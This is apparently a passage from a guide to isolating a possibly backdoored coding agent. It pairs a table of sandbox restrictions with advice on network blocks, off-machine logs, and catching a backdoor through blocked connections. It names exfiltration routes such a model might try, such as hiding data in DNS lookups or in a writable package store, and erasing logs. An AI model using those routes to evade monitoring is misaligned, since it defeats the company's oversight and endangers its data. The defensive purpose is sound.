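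| No passwords, access tokens or cloud identity in the machine | The agent has nothing to steal or renew | Tests that need real services have to run elsewhere |
| Only the tools that the work requires | Gives a payload fewer ways to act | Some tasks need a change of settings and a new round of tests |
| Free use of commands inside the machine, with approval for anything that crosses its boundary | People are more likely to read a few important requests | Some jobs wait for a person |
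| Only a text file of proposed changes leaves, and a person reads all of it before any automatic build | The build system may have credentials that the agent lacks | Developers wait longer for test results |
| A log of commands and blocked connections, stored outside the machine | The agent can't erase the evidence | The company has to protect another store of sensitive data |
| No work on logins, encryption or checks of untrusted input | A subtle flaw there does the most harm | People or a trusted model have to write that code |

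Most of the network and credential settings match the advice that Eric Paulsen of Coder, a software company, gave Help Net Security after credentials were stolen through the Python package. He also recommended credentials that expire within the hour. If a test can't run without a real service, the company using the agent could issue such a credential for a single test database with no customer data.

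The package store has to be read-only, or the agent could leave stolen data there for someone else to collect. The network block should also cover DNS lookups, because a program can hide data in the domain name it looks up. The model's server needs the same isolation from the internet, since it receives everything the agent reads.

Microsoft's guidance on OpenClaw is stricter in one respect, as Microsoft recommends that a self-hosted agent access only non-sensitive data. Giving the agent a private repository is an exception to that rule. The network block makes the exception tolerable, so it should be the last setting the company relaxes. If the agent needs documentation, someone can download a copy into the package store.

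The log of blocked connections may also reveal the backdoor. Ordinary development tools sometimes contact their makers' servers, so the company should first record the addresses that appear when a trusted model does similar work. An attempt to reach any other address is a reason to stop the job, keep a copy of the machine and read the trace around the command that made the attempt. The trigger may be in the tool result just before that command.

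The agent can run commands freely inside the sandbox because it can destroy only a copy of the repository there. The company can then focus on reviewing the proposed changes, which will later run outside the sandbox with real privileges. Changes to build scripts, outside packages, server addresses, encryption keys and the agent's own instruction file should have a second reviewer. If most of the repository is login, encryption or input-checking code, barring the agent from editing such code rules out most of the work, and the company should use a model it has better reason to trust.
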